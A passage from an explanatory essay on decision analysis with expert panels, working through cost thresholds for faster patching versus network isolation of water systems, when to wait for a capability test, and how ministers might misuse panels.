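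Isolation costs £40 million. After faster patching, a serious loss would average £100 million, and isolation would prevent 80 per cent of that. Isolation is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of a serious loss exceeds 40 / (0.8 × 100), or 50 per cent. The sceptics would reject it and the alarmed experts would impose it. The equally weighted estimate, 47.5 per cent, is just below the threshold, but performance weighting would push it above if the alarmed experts received more than about 54 per cent of the weight. Weights based on ten seed questions are too unstable to settle such a close decision.

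The official could have made these calculations with rough figures on the first day. Colson and Cooke note that quantifying uncertainty may not be worthwhile if it has little effect on the decision. The official could have required faster patching in December and consulted the panel only about isolation.

Experts who disagree about the danger can also agree about which measure is better value. Jackson and colleagues point out that risk models may give very different estimates of damage but rank the remedies in the same order. Here, each pound spent on patching prevents five times as much expected loss as a pound spent on isolation, whatever the probability of a serious loss.

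The Great Lakes study led to a similar choice between mild and drastic measures. The researchers calculated from the experts' estimates that preventing further invasions would avoid $1.45 billion of losses in the United States over 50 years. The shipping route that brought the species in would save $1.41 billion in transport costs over the same period. Closing it to ocean-going ships would therefore take 49 years to yield a net benefit, while milder measures, such as making ships change their ballast water in the deep ocean, would pay off sooner.

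Thresholds also help when security experts cannot estimate how many attackers will try. Suppose the technical panel thinks that each determined attempt has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious loss, and that the attempts are independent. Three attempts in a year would bring the probability of at least one serious loss to 14 per cent, enough to justify faster patching. It would take 14 attempts to pass 50 per cent and justify isolation. The official can then judge whether 14 such attempts in a year are plausible instead of needing a precise forecast.

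### When to wait for a test

Faster patching shouldn't wait for the £2 million test. Even if the model failed the test, the equally weighted probability of a serious loss would be 12 per cent, still above the 10 per cent threshold, so the result couldn't change the decision. Waiting three months for it would forgo about £9 million of expected benefit.

The test could change the choice about isolation. At a 47.5 per cent probability of a serious loss, isolation would prevent an expected £38 million of losses but cost £40 million, so without a test the official would narrowly decide against it. With equal weights on the two groups, the model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in the test. If it succeeds, the official should also trust the alarmed experts more, because they thought success four times as likely as the sceptics did. Their weight rises to 80 per cent, and the probability of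 a serious loss rises to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55, or 83 per cent. Isolation would then prevent about £66 million of losses, for a net gain of £26 million. If the model fails, the official still decides against isolation and gains nothing.

A 50 per cent chance of gaining £26 million is worth £13 million. If the costs and the danger are spread evenly over the year, waiting three months loses a quarter of that, which leaves about £10 million, or £8 million after paying for the test. On these figures, the test would be worth waiting for if it took less than about ten months.

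An official who already leaned towards isolation could have companies cut the links while the test went ahead, provided the links were easy to restore. If isolation meant rebuilding treatment works, it would be safer to wait for the result.

Morgan warns against treating expert elicitation as a cheap substitute for doing the science. The panel is useful here because it shows which test is worth paying for, and because the official must act even if the test is late or its result is unclear. The official should also set the decision date in advance, because companies that dislike isolation could otherwise always ask for one more test.

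### The minister's part of the decision

A minister could use a panel to make a political choice look like a technical one. The experts can estimate how many households would lose their water supply, but they have no special authority to say how much is worth spending to prevent that, or whether customers should pay for it through their bills. If the minister valued the same damage at £100 million instead of £200 million, both thresholds would double. The sceptics' 15 per cent estimate would no longer justify faster patching, and isolation would not be worth its cost even if a serious loss were certain.

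A minister could also influence the result by choosing who sits on the panel. The flame-retardant study concluded that its mix of experts had almost certainly affected the outcome.

The official can make both kinds of manipulation harder by publishing the names of the panel members, the value placed on the damage and the resulting thresholds before the experts answer. Ministers may still overrule the result, perhaps because they would pay extra to avoid even a small chance of a disaster. That is a legitimate reason, but they should present it as their own, not the panel's.
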